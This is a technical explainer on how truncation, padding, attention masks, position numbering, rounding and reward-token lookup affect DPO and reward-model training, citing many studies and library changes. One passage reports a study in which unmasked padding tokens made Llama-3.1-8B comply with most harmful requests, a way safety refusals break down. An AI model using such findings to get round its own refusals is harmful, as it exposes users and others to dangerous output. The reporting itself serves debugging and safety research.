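Cutting the end of a response does little harm if the reason for the preference has already appeared. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by keeping only the first part of every response, as a fixed share of its length. They trained reward models from Google's Gemma-2b-it on three preference datasets and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent:

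| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Training on half of each response worked about as well as training on the whole, and for the RLHFlow data it worked better. Large changes on individual subsets offset each other, so a developer who checked only the total would have missed them. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on the chat questions fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on the reasoning questions rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. With the RLHFlow data cut to 50%, reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Qi and colleagues attribute improvements to removing noise from the later text. Changes this large also suggest that the subset scores are unstable for such a small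 model.

DPO gave a similar result. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, with a correction for length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 21.5% before training. Training on full responses raised the score to 24.9%, compared with 25.2% for the first half of each response and 23.5% for the first third. With only the first quarter, the score was 21.1%, so the benefit had disappeared. In the pair with a 950-token prompt, keeping the start leaves about a quarter of the preferred response and 37% of the rejected one, which is in the range where Qi and colleagues began to see losses.

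They also checked whether the pattern arises only because language models wrote the responses. On a dataset of responses written by people, reward model accuracy was 70.1% with full responses, 70.6% with the first half and 67.1% with the first quarter. The early part of a human answer evidently also contains much of the signal. Qi and colleagues do not recommend truncation on these grounds, and warn that it may improve benchmark scores while producing a "shallow alignment" that moves the model further from what people value.

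A fixed token limit differs from these experiments in one important respect. Qi and colleagues cut both responses by the same proportion, whereas a limit often cuts only one response. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that the relation between the two lengths can matter more than the amount removed. Their method shortens the longer response to the length of the shorter one. They compared it with proportional cuts, using a model based on Mistral-7B, and measured the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2:

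| Training method and cut | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original lengths | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO, equal lengths | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO, original lengths | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO, equal lengths | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The percentages in the equal-length rows are of the text that remained after both responses were made the same length. Equal lengths scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 13 points. With original lengths, the SimPO scores rise, fall and rise again as more text is kept, which suggests that chance accounts for several points in any one cell. But chance is unlikely to explain why equal lengths scored higher all eight times.

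In theory, comparing two equally long beginnings leads to the same best policy as comparing whole responses, provided that each beginning also gets credit for the reward still to come. Nobody can compute that credit directly, so Xiao and colleagues leave it out of their method. To justify this, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two language models complete them several times, and scored the results with a reward model. The gap between preferred and rejected beginnings appeared early, grew, and then levelled off, after which the remaining text added little to the difference.

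The assumption fails for some pairs. To find out how often, Xiao and colleagues completed the shortened responses with a language model and checked whether the original ranking held. It held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. In a separate comparison with SimPO, the method lost 2.8 points where the ranking held in 93.8% of cases, and gained 2.0 and 2.9 points where it held in 98.5% and 98.9%. Yet DPO gained 11.8 points on the dataset with the lowest rate, 91.4%, so the rate does not predict the benefit across set-ups. Xiao and colleagues partly attribute that low rate to the completing model, which wrote differently from the models behind the data. They expect the method to fail where the end of a response decides its quality, as in a mathematical solution whose final answer is wrong.

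Cutting both responses to the shorter length made outputs 11 to 19% shorter with DPO in four model set-ups, but 9 and 11% longer with SimPO in the two set-ups that started from base models. The DPO results complicate the argument about missing endings. If the token count includes EOS, the cut removes EOS from the longer response in every unequal pair, which is the same asymmetry as in the pair with a 900-token prompt. That might be expected to lengthen outputs wherever the preferred response is usually the longer one. However, the cut also stops DPO from counting the extra tokens of long responses, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the missing EOS.

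Truncation had its largest effect on safety. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with DPO on pairs in which the safer response was preferred, then gave them harmful requests and had a classifier judge the answers. Cutting responses to equal length raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for the Mistral model and from 78.3% to 87.3% for a Llama 3 model. They argue that a refusal differs from a compliant answer in its first few words, so removing the rest focuses training on the tokens that matter. An experimenter comparing two alignment methods under different truncation rules could mistake an effect of this size for a difference between the methods.

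TRL can do almost the same thing with its ld_alpha setting. Setting it to 0 leaves all tokens beyond the shared length out of the loss. For DPO this is equivalent to cutting them, because a token's log-probability does not depend on the text after it.

### Current defaults

The DPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library now keeps the start of the row by default. The option to keep the end still works but is due for removal in version 2.0.0. An earlier edition of the manual, from before version 0.29, lists keeping the end as the default. If a developer upgraded without setting the option, the long pairs would have gone from having mismatched prompts to having missing endings, with no change to the training script. The table of changed defaults in the guide to moving from version 0 to version 1 omits truncation.

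In the discussion on GitHub, albertvillanova proposed in March 2026 that TRL drop the choice and always keep the start. Another maintainer, qgallouedec, compared five other libraries:

| Library | Treatment of long DPO examples |
|---|---|
| torchtune | keeps the start by default; can keep the end |
| OpenRLHF | no option found to keep the end; forces the last token to EOS |
| LLaMA-Factory | mostly keeps the start |
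| Unsloth | mostly leaves the matter to TRL |
| Axolotl | mostly follows TRL; drops pairs that are too long |

qgallouedec concluded that keeping the end was unusual for DPO, and did not look at research papers because that would take longer and probably lead to the same conclusion. The comparison therefore establishes what is customary, and leaves open which method trains the better model. qgallouedec also thought that dropping overlong examples made more sense than cutting them, and suggested a "drop" option for the future. albertvillanova agreed to keep the setting so that it could hold such an option, and the original proposal was closed. The current DPO manual lists keeping the start as the only supported value.

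According to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, TRL's reward-model trainer already drops a pair if either row exceeds the limit, which is also 1,024 tokens by default. DPO would therefore train on damaged versions of all three pairs in the first table, while the reward model would train on none of them. A researcher who used the same dataset and default settings to compare DPO with reinforcement learning from a reward model would be comparing methods trained on different data.

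The size of that difference depends on how many pairs exceed the limit, and published figures are scarce. Huang and colleagues plot the lengths of their prompts and responses but don't report what share of posts lost a paragraph, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how much of their data exceeded their 512-token limit. *reducing memory* advises developers to plot the length distribution before choosing a limit. For preference data, plotting the lengths of single rows is not enough, because the harm depends on both rows of a pair. It would be more useful to count separately the pairs that lose both responses, those in which only one response loses its EOS token, and those in which the two prompts no longer match.

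## Padding, masks and position numbers

Truncation changes only the rows over the length limit, but almost every batch needs padding, because two conversations rarely have the same number of tokens. With a correct attention mask and correct position indices, padding should affect the results only through floating-point rounding.

### Why sampling pads on the left

A language model writes by predicting a token from the last position in the row, adding it to the end and repeating. Suppose a batch contains a six-token prompt and a four-token prompt. With P for a prompt token and a dot for filler, the shorter row can take two forms:

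```
padded on the right    P P P P . .   next token goes here
padded on the left     . . P P P P   next token goes here
```

With right padding, a simple sampling program would read its prediction from a padding position and write the response after the padding, separated from the prompt. With left padding, every prompt ends in the last column, so the response follows directly. Huang and colleagues therefore padded prompts on the left to 512 tokens for PPO sampling, but padded complete sequences on the right when training the reward model.

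Training can use right padding because the whole sequence already exists. Right padding is also safer: no token attends to later ones, so padding after the last real token cannot influence any real token, even if the attention mask is wrong. A missing mask may therefore do no harm in DPO training with right padding, provided the loss excludes the padding positions. The same code may then corrupt the output when it samples from left-padded prompts, because without a mask the real tokens attend to the padding before them.

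Sampling needs left padding only if the program works on a rectangular array. Inference engines such as vLLM accept each prompt as its own list of tokens and need no padding between the prompt and the response.

### Counting only the real tokens

The padding side stops mattering if the mask hides the filler and the position indices count only real tokens. The usual formula for the positions is the running sum of the mask, minus the mask. For two filler tokens followed by four real ones:

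```
mask             0 0 1 1 1 1
running sum      0 0 1 2 3 4
minus the mask   0 0 0 1 2 3
```

The first real token gets position 0, as it would without padding. The padding tokens also get position 0, which is harmless because no real token attends to them.

Huang and colleagues checked this rule on GPT-2 when they reproduced an older OpenAI project. OpenAI's code had put two filler tokens between a one-token prompt and a three-token response, and the rule gives that sequence the position numbers 0 1 1 1 2 3. They moved the filler to the front, recalculated the positions and ran the sequence through Hugging Face's version of the model. The two versions' printed outputs for the four real tokens agreed to within about 0.0001. The outputs at the filler positions differed, but they aren't used.

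A program should apply the rule only once. Hugging Face's sampling function already computes positions from the mask, and when Huang and colleagues also passed in their own, generation collapsed.

The mask itself can also be wrong. Many programs build it by marking every token that differs from the padding token, and many developers use the EOS token as padding because GPT-2 and similar models have no padding token. In the earlier example, where EOS is token 2 and closes every turn, the row for "No." would then become:

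```
tokens       1  3 11 12 13 14  2  4 21 25  2
mask         1  1  1  1  1  1  0  1  1  1  0
positions    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  6  7  8  9
```

The model can no longer attend to the token that ends the user's turn, and every later token has a position one too low. A separate padding token avoids this, and so does a mask built from each row's recorded length. Huang and colleagues added a separate token, but its number lies outside GPT-2's table of token vectors. Their code therefore replaces it with token 0 just before the model runs and relies on the mask to hide it.

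Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) proved a more general version of the requirement for left-padded text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. In exact arithmetic, the amount of padding makes no difference if the mask hides the filler, the position rule is unaffected by shifting every position equally, and three other conditions hold. The program must read its output from the same real token, a common source of errors in reward models under left padding. Any stored results from earlier tokens must use the same position numbering, and no other operation may depend on a token's column.

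### How training libraries arrange a rollout

After sampling, a reinforcement learning program stores prompts and responses together, and libraries do this differently. Take a rollout with four prompt tokens and two response tokens, and another with two and three. R stands for a response token:

```
            first rollout     second rollout
NeMo RL     P P P P R R       P P R R R .
verl        P P P P R R .     . . P P R R R
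SkyRL       P P P P R R       . P P R R R
```

NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL* specifies right padding everywhere, including after generation. Responses then start in a different column in each row, so the library keeps a list of lengths to locate them. A code change for verl by PopSoda2002 (2025) pads prompts on the left and responses on the right and joins the two masks, so all responses start in the same column. Huang and colleagues' PPO batches use the same layout, with 512 columns for the prompt and 53 for the response. SkyRL puts all the padding first, so all responses end in the last column.

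The position rule gives the second rollout positions 0 to 4 in every layout. Code that assumes the wrong layout is a greater risk. In SkyRL's layout, the last three columns contain the whole response in both rows, plus one prompt token in the first row that another mask removes. In NeMo RL's layout, the last three columns of the second rollout would be two response tokens and a filler token, but nothing raises an error because the array has the expected shape. NVIDIA supplies a function that checks whether all the filler comes after the real tokens and starts at the recorded length. It would catch a row in either of the other layouts if that row had filler in front.

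### When positions follow the columns

If a program numbers the columns instead of the real tokens, the left-padded prompt above gets positions 2, 3, 4, 5 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3. The effect depends on how the model uses positions.

GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions. It stores a vector for each position number and adds it to the token's own vector. Two filler tokens in front therefore change the position vector added to every real token, so the model receives a different input.

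Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use rotary positions. They rotate the vectors that attention compares, called queries and keys, by an angle proportional to the position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the comparison between a query q at position m and a key k at position n, both shifted by s, is

$$(R_{m+s}\,q)^{\top}(R_{n+s}\,k) = q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

With rotary positions, only the distance between tokens matters, so the shift from correctly masked filler at the start of a row cancels, however much filler there is. Filler between the prompt and the response changes the distance between them if positions follow the columns. Two filler tokens there put the first response token three places after the end of the prompt instead of one.

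Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers from scratch, based on the designs of BERT and GPT-2, and kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing. When they changed only the padded length, about 10% of predicted labels changed. Labels changed in about one in five comparisons for the left-padded GPT-2 classifiers and in none for the right-padded BERT classifiers. Numbering positions by counting only real tokens removed the effect, and going back to column positions restored it. No labels changed in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which uses rotary positions.

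Correcting position numbers only at inference can make results worse. When Kasa and colleagues applied the real-token rule to classifiers trained with column positions, accuracy fell or the predictions collapsed. A reward model with learned absolute positions therefore needs the rule it was trained with, even if that rule is poor, until someone retrains the model.

### The effect of the padding side when the set-up is correct

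Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on right-padded rows, but during PPO the models scored rollouts whose prompts were padded on the left. To see whether this mattered, the researchers scored the human-written summaries both ways with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, adjusting the attention mask. The average score differed by 0.000544, while the model's scores on validation data had a standard deviation of about 1.9.

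Even if a difference of that size affected only one response in a pair, it would change the predicted chance that a judge prefers that response by at most 0.014 percentage points. But the measured difference is an average of positive and negative changes, so individual scores may have moved further. The Pythia models tested also use rotary positions, so the test could not have revealed a uniform shift in the position indices. A script by vwxyzjn, the account that hosts the project's code, prints individual scores for a smaller model under both layouts and at two batch sizes, so developers can repeat the check on a few examples.

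Training with one side or the other also seems to make little difference. In work on turning Google's Gemma 2 into a classifier, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned it with each padding side and averaged its scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The versions that kept the model's usual attention, in which tokens see only earlier ones, are the closest to a reward model:

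| Model size | Left padding | Right padding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| 9 billion parameters | 90.6 | 90.4 |

Suganthan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between left and right padding. This makes it less likely that the padding side itself caused the gap between the two in Cheng and colleagues' early experiment. A uniform shift in the position indices cannot explain that gap, because the model, LLaMA-7B, uses rotary position embeddings, whose effect on attention depends only on the distance between tokens.

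Models with a separate encoder are less restricted in how their prompts are padded. T5 processes the whole prompt with one network and generates the response with another, so its prompts don't need left padding. In *Pad prompts to the right in T5 examples and add EOS token*, a user of the training library trlX logged PPO runs of a small T5 model with the original code, with left padding and with right padding. The user logged only one run per setting and reported no conclusion, so the runs add no evidence about the size of the effect.

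### When the model can see the filler

The results are very different if the mask is wrong. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They left these tokens unmasked to imitate a programming error, such as forgetting to pass the attention mask to Hugging Face's transformers library. Their results therefore describe that error and are not evidence against padding with a correct mask.

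Himelstein and colleagues first compared the models' internal activations with and without filler on 128 ordinary instructions. The activations drifted most in the two Llama 2 models and the smallest Qwen models. They then measured text quality by comparing the models' answers to 128 questions against reference answers. Quality fell sharply with four or more filler tokens in both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B. When asked "Are you a human?", Llama-2-7B still gave a sensible answer with four filler tokens in front of the question, returned nothing with eight, and produced a jumble of numbers and word fragments with 16.

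The Gemma models were largely unaffected. Their answers kept their quality at every amount of filler, and some scores even rose.

The results on social bias and refusals come from Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of stereotyped answers, the model's bias about age fell as the number of filler tokens increased. Its bias about physical appearance, in questions without enough information to answer, rose up to 16 tokens and then fell. Because the bias results show no consistent direction, some of the changes may be due to chance. The model refused most of 200 harmful requests when there were fewer than 32 filler tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them when there were 128.

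Preference training can add more than 128 filler tokens to a prompt. Huang and colleagues pad every prompt to 512 tokens, so a 300-token post has 212 filler tokens in front of it. Without their mask, the policy would have sampled its rollouts in worse conditions than any that Himelstein and colleagues tested. Shorter prompts get more filler, so the damage would fall mainly on them. An experimenter who compared refusals on short harmful requests and long harmless ones could mistake this damage for a difference in how the model treats harmful and harmless requests.

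### Rounding that depends on the batch

Even with a correct mask and correct positions, two padding layouts often give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, bf16, a common training format, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the rounding errors much smaller, but the order still affects the result.

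The order depends on the shape of the batch. Graphics processors run matrix multiplication and attention through small programs called kernels, and the software chooses a kernel, or how to split up a long sum, based on the size of the input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the same multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. A row's result changes because the rest of the batch, or its padded length, has changed. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make outputs repeatable, describes how these differences pass from layer to layer and can eventually change a token.

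The size of the effect depends heavily on the number format. When Kasa and colleagues varied the batch shape for their classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, no labels changed in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the largest shift in a prediction was 56.7 percentage points, and the labels that changed were mostly those where two classes were nearly tied.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt was left-padded to 128 tokens, and the model always chose the most likely next token, so between two runs only the batch size changed (4, 8 or 16):

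| Number format | Rows with a different first token | Rows with different tokens by the 20th |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | none | none |
| fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |

fp16 has three more bits of precision than bf16 but a smaller range. Khatri found no systematic direction in the changes to the activations, which suggests that batch size adds noise to a comparison without favouring either side.

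Scores for a fixed text are much more stable than sampled text. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations much as a reward model's final layer does. When batch size or number format changed, 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed, compared with 12.9% on rows where the generated text had already diverged. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026), a study of scoring software, found that a reward model's scores on a CPU were identical to the last bit at batch sizes 1 and 8. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that number format and quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) caused the largest numerical differences, and batch size caused some of the smallest.

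Batch-dependent rounding is therefore likely to be negligible in DPO and reward model training, which use fixed text. It can still make a correct program look faulty. If the program computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance with a different batch size from the one used in training, the log-ratios at the first training step will not be exactly 0.

Reinforcement learning is more exposed to numerical differences, because it samples long texts and then recomputes their probabilities. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When a trainer recomputed the log-probabilities of rollouts, they matched the sampler's exactly for between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens, depending on the set-up. The sampler processes the response one token at a time and the trainer processes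 it all at once, so the two add numbers in different orders even for the same batch.

Xin and colleagues built a system that fixes the choice of kernel so that trainer and sampler produce bit-identical results. In a GRPO run in bf16, training collapsed with the standard software and stayed stable with theirs. They tested only one training recipe, chosen because it was known to be fragile, so the result shows that rounding can destabilize training but not how often it does. Exact agreement made sampling 3% slower per token and a whole training step up to 18% slower. The deterministic modes already built into two common inference engines were slower still, taking 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding as a remedy, bringing batches to a fixed shape so that fast standard kernels always add in the same order.

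### A padded length that corrupted Gemma 4

Padding can cause a large error even when the mask and positions are right. *Bug Report* (atbolsh, 2026) describes a fault in the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The test prompt had 282 tokens, including one image. For 12 of the 13 amounts of left padding tested, the largest change in the model's raw output scores was between about 0.4 and 0.7, which is ordinary bf16 rounding. With seven padding tokens, the largest change was 40, and the most likely next token became a marker for audio.

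This was hard to see in the final text because decoding removes special tokens. Without padding, the model answered a question about colours with a full sentence saying that the image contained red, yellow, green and blue squares on a light gray background. With seven padding tokens, it listed "a yellow rectangle, a red rectangle" and so on, a change that could be mistaken for normal variation between samples. Padding did not affect text-only prompts at any of the amounts tested.

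In further tests, atbolsh traced the fault to total padded lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 32, such as 289. Google reproduced the fault and passed it to an internal team, but the discussion includes neither a cause nor a fix. If padded lengths are spread evenly, about 3% of batches would have such a length, and every padded image prompt in them would be at risk. Padding every prompt to 512 tokens would never trigger the fault, while padding to 513 would trigger it in every batch.

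## Reading the reward from the right token

A program can read the reward from the wrong token even when the mask and positions are correct. A reward model produces a number for every token in the row, and the program keeps one as the score. If it keeps the wrong one, the result still looks like an ordinary score, so nothing raises an error.

### Only one position has training behind it

The reward model's extra layer can convert the internal state at any position into a number. The training loss uses only the number at the last real token, normally the EOS token, so training sets no target for the others. The earlier numbers are also computed from incomplete text, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

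Huang and colleagues printed all the numbers for one summary, written by a policy with 1 billion parameters and scored by a reward model of the same size. The summary begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?". These are the values at its first three and last four tokens:

```
token     Be     en    with   ...    me   alone    ?    EOS
value   -4.87  -4.47  -5.85   ...  -3.93  -1.83  0.24  0.65
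```

The reward is 0.65, the value at the EOS token. Almost all the other values are negative, and Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with all their policies and reward models.

The minus signs have no meaning, because a constant added to every score cancels in the margin. The researchers set the zero point after training by shifting the output so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average. A wrong lookup is harmful because the score differs between positions. In this example, reading one token too early lowers the score by 0.41, two tokens by 2.48 and three tokens by 4.58. For comparison, the scores of the 1-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of about 1.66 on validation data.

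Suppose two responses would both score 0.65 at their EOS tokens, but the program reads the second response's score two tokens early. The margin between them is then 2.48 instead of 0, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first response rises from 50% to 92%.

The numbers at earlier positions can become meaningful with further training. In Huang and colleagues' PPO runs, the value network, which predicts the reward still to come, starts as a copy of the reward model, so at first its values before the EOS token are also mostly negative. PPO then trains it at every token, and it gradually becomes something like a reward model for unfinished text.

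DPO doesn't require choosing a token to read the reward from, because its implicit reward is a sum over all the response tokens. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order as their reward models, and the DPO models ranked validation pairs less accurately at all three model sizes. They suspect that one of several causes is the difference in which tokens the loss applies to.

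### Finding the last real token

To find the score, a program must find where each row's real tokens end. The rejected response in the earlier example, "Yes, very.", has five tokens including EOS. The first two rows below show this response without its prompt and with three padding tokens (0). The third row is a rollout with padding before the prompt " hot?" and after the response "No.", and it also has five real tokens and three padding tokens.

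```
index               0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
padded right       22 23 24 25  2  0  0  0
padded left         0  0  0 22 23 24 25  2
rollout             0  0 13 14 21 25  2  0
```

The EOS token (2) is at index 4, 7 and 6 respectively. Three common-sense rules for finding it give these results:

| Rule | Padded right | Padded left | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the real tokens, minus one | 4 | 4 (wrong) | 4 (wrong) |
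| Index of the first padding token, minus one | 4 | −1, which means 7 | −1, which means 7 (wrong) |
| Highest index with a real token | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The counting rule gives 5 − 1 = 4 in every case. With left padding, index 4 holds the comma after "Yes", so the score reflects only "Yes,". In general, the rule reads a left-padded row too early by the number of filler tokens. If a row has at least as many filler tokens as real ones, the rule reads a filler token, and the score does not depend on the response.

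The size of this error depends on which rows share a batch. The longest row has no padding, so its score is correct, but the program reads the score too early in every shorter row. If the values before the EOS token are low, as in the summary above, the error lowers the scores of short responses and could look like a preference for long ones. A developer who tests the model on one example at a time will miss the error, because a batch of one normally has no padding.

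The second rule gives −1 for a left-padded row, because the first padding token is at index 0. In Python, index −1 means the last item in a list, so the rule finds the right token by accident. In the rollout, the last item is padding, so the rule picks the wrong token. vwxyzjn's script comparing padding layouts avoids this problem by searching for padding only in the columns after the prompt. In the example above, the response starts at index 4 and the first padding token from there on is at index 7, so subtracting one gives 6. If there is no padding after the response, the script uses the last token in the row.

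The third rule works for all three layouts, provided that the program can tell filler from real tokens.

### When the padding token is also the EOS token

If the EOS token also serves as padding, a program can't tell the two apart by number. With 2 as the padding token, the row for "No." from the first example, padded on the right to 13 tokens, becomes:

```
index    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
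token    1  3 11 12 13 14  2  4 21 25  2  2  2
```

The score should come from index 10, where the response ends. The rule that takes the highest index with a real token gives 9, the full stop, because it treats the response's EOS token as padding. The counting rule counts nine tokens with an ID other than 2 and gives index 8, the word "No". Its error grows by one position for every earlier turn that ends in an EOS token.

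The rule that looks for the first padding token finds the token that closes the user's turn, at index 6, and subtracts one, so it reads the reward at the question mark in "Is ice hot?". The preferred and rejected rows are identical up to that point, so both responses get the same score and the reward model learns nothing from the pair. The same thing happens when a prompt fills the whole length limit. Searching for the first EOS token without subtracting one has the same result, since index 6 is also part of the prompt.

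Interconnects describes Hugging Face's code as reading the reward at the first unmasked EOS token. This works for single texts with one EOS token at the end, but fails when a template ends every turn with that token.

Reading one token before EOS is less serious if the program does so consistently, because a reward model that learns to score at the full stop can also score there in use. But the score can't reflect whether EOS followed, so a finished answer and one that hit a length limit at the same full stop get the same score. Reading from different positions in training and use is a larger risk. In the summary above, that alone would change the score from 0.65 to 0.24.

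A separate padding token or a recorded length for each row can correct a wrong mask, and either works here too. Another option is to read the reward at a special token that appears nowhere else. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer GPT systems do this.

### The repair in Hugging Face Transformers

Many open reward models use the sequence-classification classes in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which add an output layer to a language model and choose the token position from which to read the reward. The library has a separate class for each model family, so a faulty rule for finding that position can occur in many classes.

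*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) first corrected Google's Gemma "and probably other models". The change, number 35911, then grew to cover all the library's sequence-classification models, including the versions for TensorFlow, a second machine learning framework. Rocketknight1 merged it after a reviewer approved it on 30 January 2025.

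BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, kept the old rule for almost a year and a half longer. Its classification class still counted the real tokens and subtracted one to choose which token to read. In June 2026, change number 46782 replaced this rule with the one from the general fix. Sun explains in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* that the old rule was right only under right padding. With left padding, it read an earlier token and returned "silently wrong logits and loss" (logits are the model's raw output values). According to Sun, BioGPT's class was the last to use the old rule among those for decoder models, which process each token without using later ones.

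The loss was wrong too, so the fault affected training as well as scoring. A developer who trained such a classifier on left-padded batches was training whatever position the count reached, which varied with the padding. Upgrading the library corrects the lookup but doesn't change the weights, so the program would then read the score from a position that had received little training, and the model needs retraining. After the upgrade, a model trained with right padding can safely score left-padded rows without retraining.

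### One reward model, three accuracies

The best documented case of unstable reward scores comes from RewardBench, a benchmark and software package for evaluating reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give a reward model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and report how often it scores the preferred one higher. The developers later added a command that runs the same comparison on any preference dataset. A user ran it three times with the same model and the same UltraFeedback test data, changing only the batch size:

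| Batch size | Agreement with the preference labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% |
| 2 | 47.6% |
| 3 | 48.0% |

The model was Beaver-7B-v1.0-cost, a cost model. Higher scores mean more harmful responses, which may be why it agreed with fewer than half of the labels.

Interconnects reports that the developers stopped other work to look for the cause and found several faults that could make scores unreliable. The first affected reward models built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The developers put five copies of one text into a batch, checked that the tokens were identical, and got five different scores: −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. A reward model of another type returned −1.1133 all five times.

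Interconnects attributes this to Hugging Face's batch code for DeBERTa, which gave no warning. Ordinary rounding can hardly explain a gap of 0.77 between identical rows, but dropout could if the program had left it on. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so each row would pass through a slightly different network. Huang and colleagues turned it off in all their training, partly because it makes a token's log-probability impossible to reproduce. Interconnects doesn't mention checking for dropout, and the second model's agreement wouldn't rule it out if that model has none.

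Truncation caused another fault. In the Mistral-7B rows that began with two BOS tokens, it had removed the EOS token, although the tokenizer was set to add one. A program that expects to read the reward at EOS then has to take it from a word in the middle of the response, where the model has had no training. (In PPO, Huang and colleagues replace the score of a response without an EOS token with a constant penalty.)

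A standard reward model needs one output, but Interconnects found that many public models have more. Some have extra outputs intentionally, for example to score several qualities separately. With the others, a program may read the wrong output even if it finds the right token. The developers also switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which reduced the variation but did not remove it.

They turned off truncation in the software and moved the padding to the left, then scored 985 UltraFeedback pairs with several models and batch sizes. The table gives agreement in per cent, and the last column gives the average margin at batch size 1.

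| Model and set-up | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 5 | Batch 20 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward model | 76.4 | – | – | 77.1 | 77.6 | 2.64 |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | 59.0 | – | – | 59.9 | 60.0 | 0.82 |
| Beaver, correct template | 45.2 | – | 46.0 | 45.6 | 46.1 | −0.16 |
| Beaver, wrong template | 46.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 46.5 | −0.09 |
| Beaver, wrong template, without the two changes | 43.1 | – | – | 47.7 | – | −0.09 |

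Interconnects labels the last two rows inconsistently. It describes both runs as lacking the truncation and padding changes, but then introduces only the last one as the run "without the fixes", so the fourth row probably includes them.

Beaver's scores separated the preferred and rejected responses less clearly with the wrong template than with the correct one. Its agreement with the labels rose slightly, but Beaver measures harm, so a rise toward 50% with a smaller average margin is not an improvement.

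The averages also help rule out a lookup error after the move to left padding. If the software pads only to the longest row, a batch of one has no filler, while a batch of 20 has plenty. With the counting rule, the program would then have read the reward too early in most rows of the larger batches, and the average score would have changed noticeably. But the strong model's average for preferred responses was 4.246 at batch size 1 and 4.237 at batch size 20.

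### Ties as a likely cause

In the last row of the table, Beaver's agreement rose from 425 to 470 of 985 pairs, or 4.6 percentage points, when the batch size increased from 1 to 5. This is puzzling because the average score of the preferred responses changed by less than 0.0001 and that of the rejected ones by about 0.0003, and the average margin got very slightly worse.

A faulty lookup is a poor explanation because it would have shifted the averages. If it had changed 1% of the scores by one point in the same direction, the average would have shifted by 0.01.

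Random noise in close pairs doesn't fit the result either. Noise should turn some losses into wins and some wins into losses, so most of the changes should cancel. Even if all 985 pairs had changed in a random direction, the typical net change would be only about 31, the square root of 985. The actual net change was 45, even though noise this small could affect only the closest pairs.

Exact ties would explain it. Lambert and colleagues count a win only when the preferred response scores higher, so a tie counts as a loss. If a prompt fills the length limit and the program keeps the start of the row, truncation cuts off both responses and leaves two identical rows. At batch size 1, the program gives both rows exactly the same score, so the pair is always a loss. In larger batches, the two rows are processed alongside different rows and often have different amounts of padding, so rounding can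 give them slightly different scores. The preferred response then scores higher about half the time. An extra 45 wins would require about 90 tied pairs, or 9% of the test set.

Two other results fit this explanation. In the user's original report, nearly all the increase came between batch sizes 1 and 2, as expected if any difference in the calculations breaks the ties. If the fourth row includes the two changes, they raised agreement at batch size 1 from 43.1% to 46.6% but lowered it at batch size 5. The padding side should not affect a batch without padding, so truncation is the likely reason for the increase at batch size 1.

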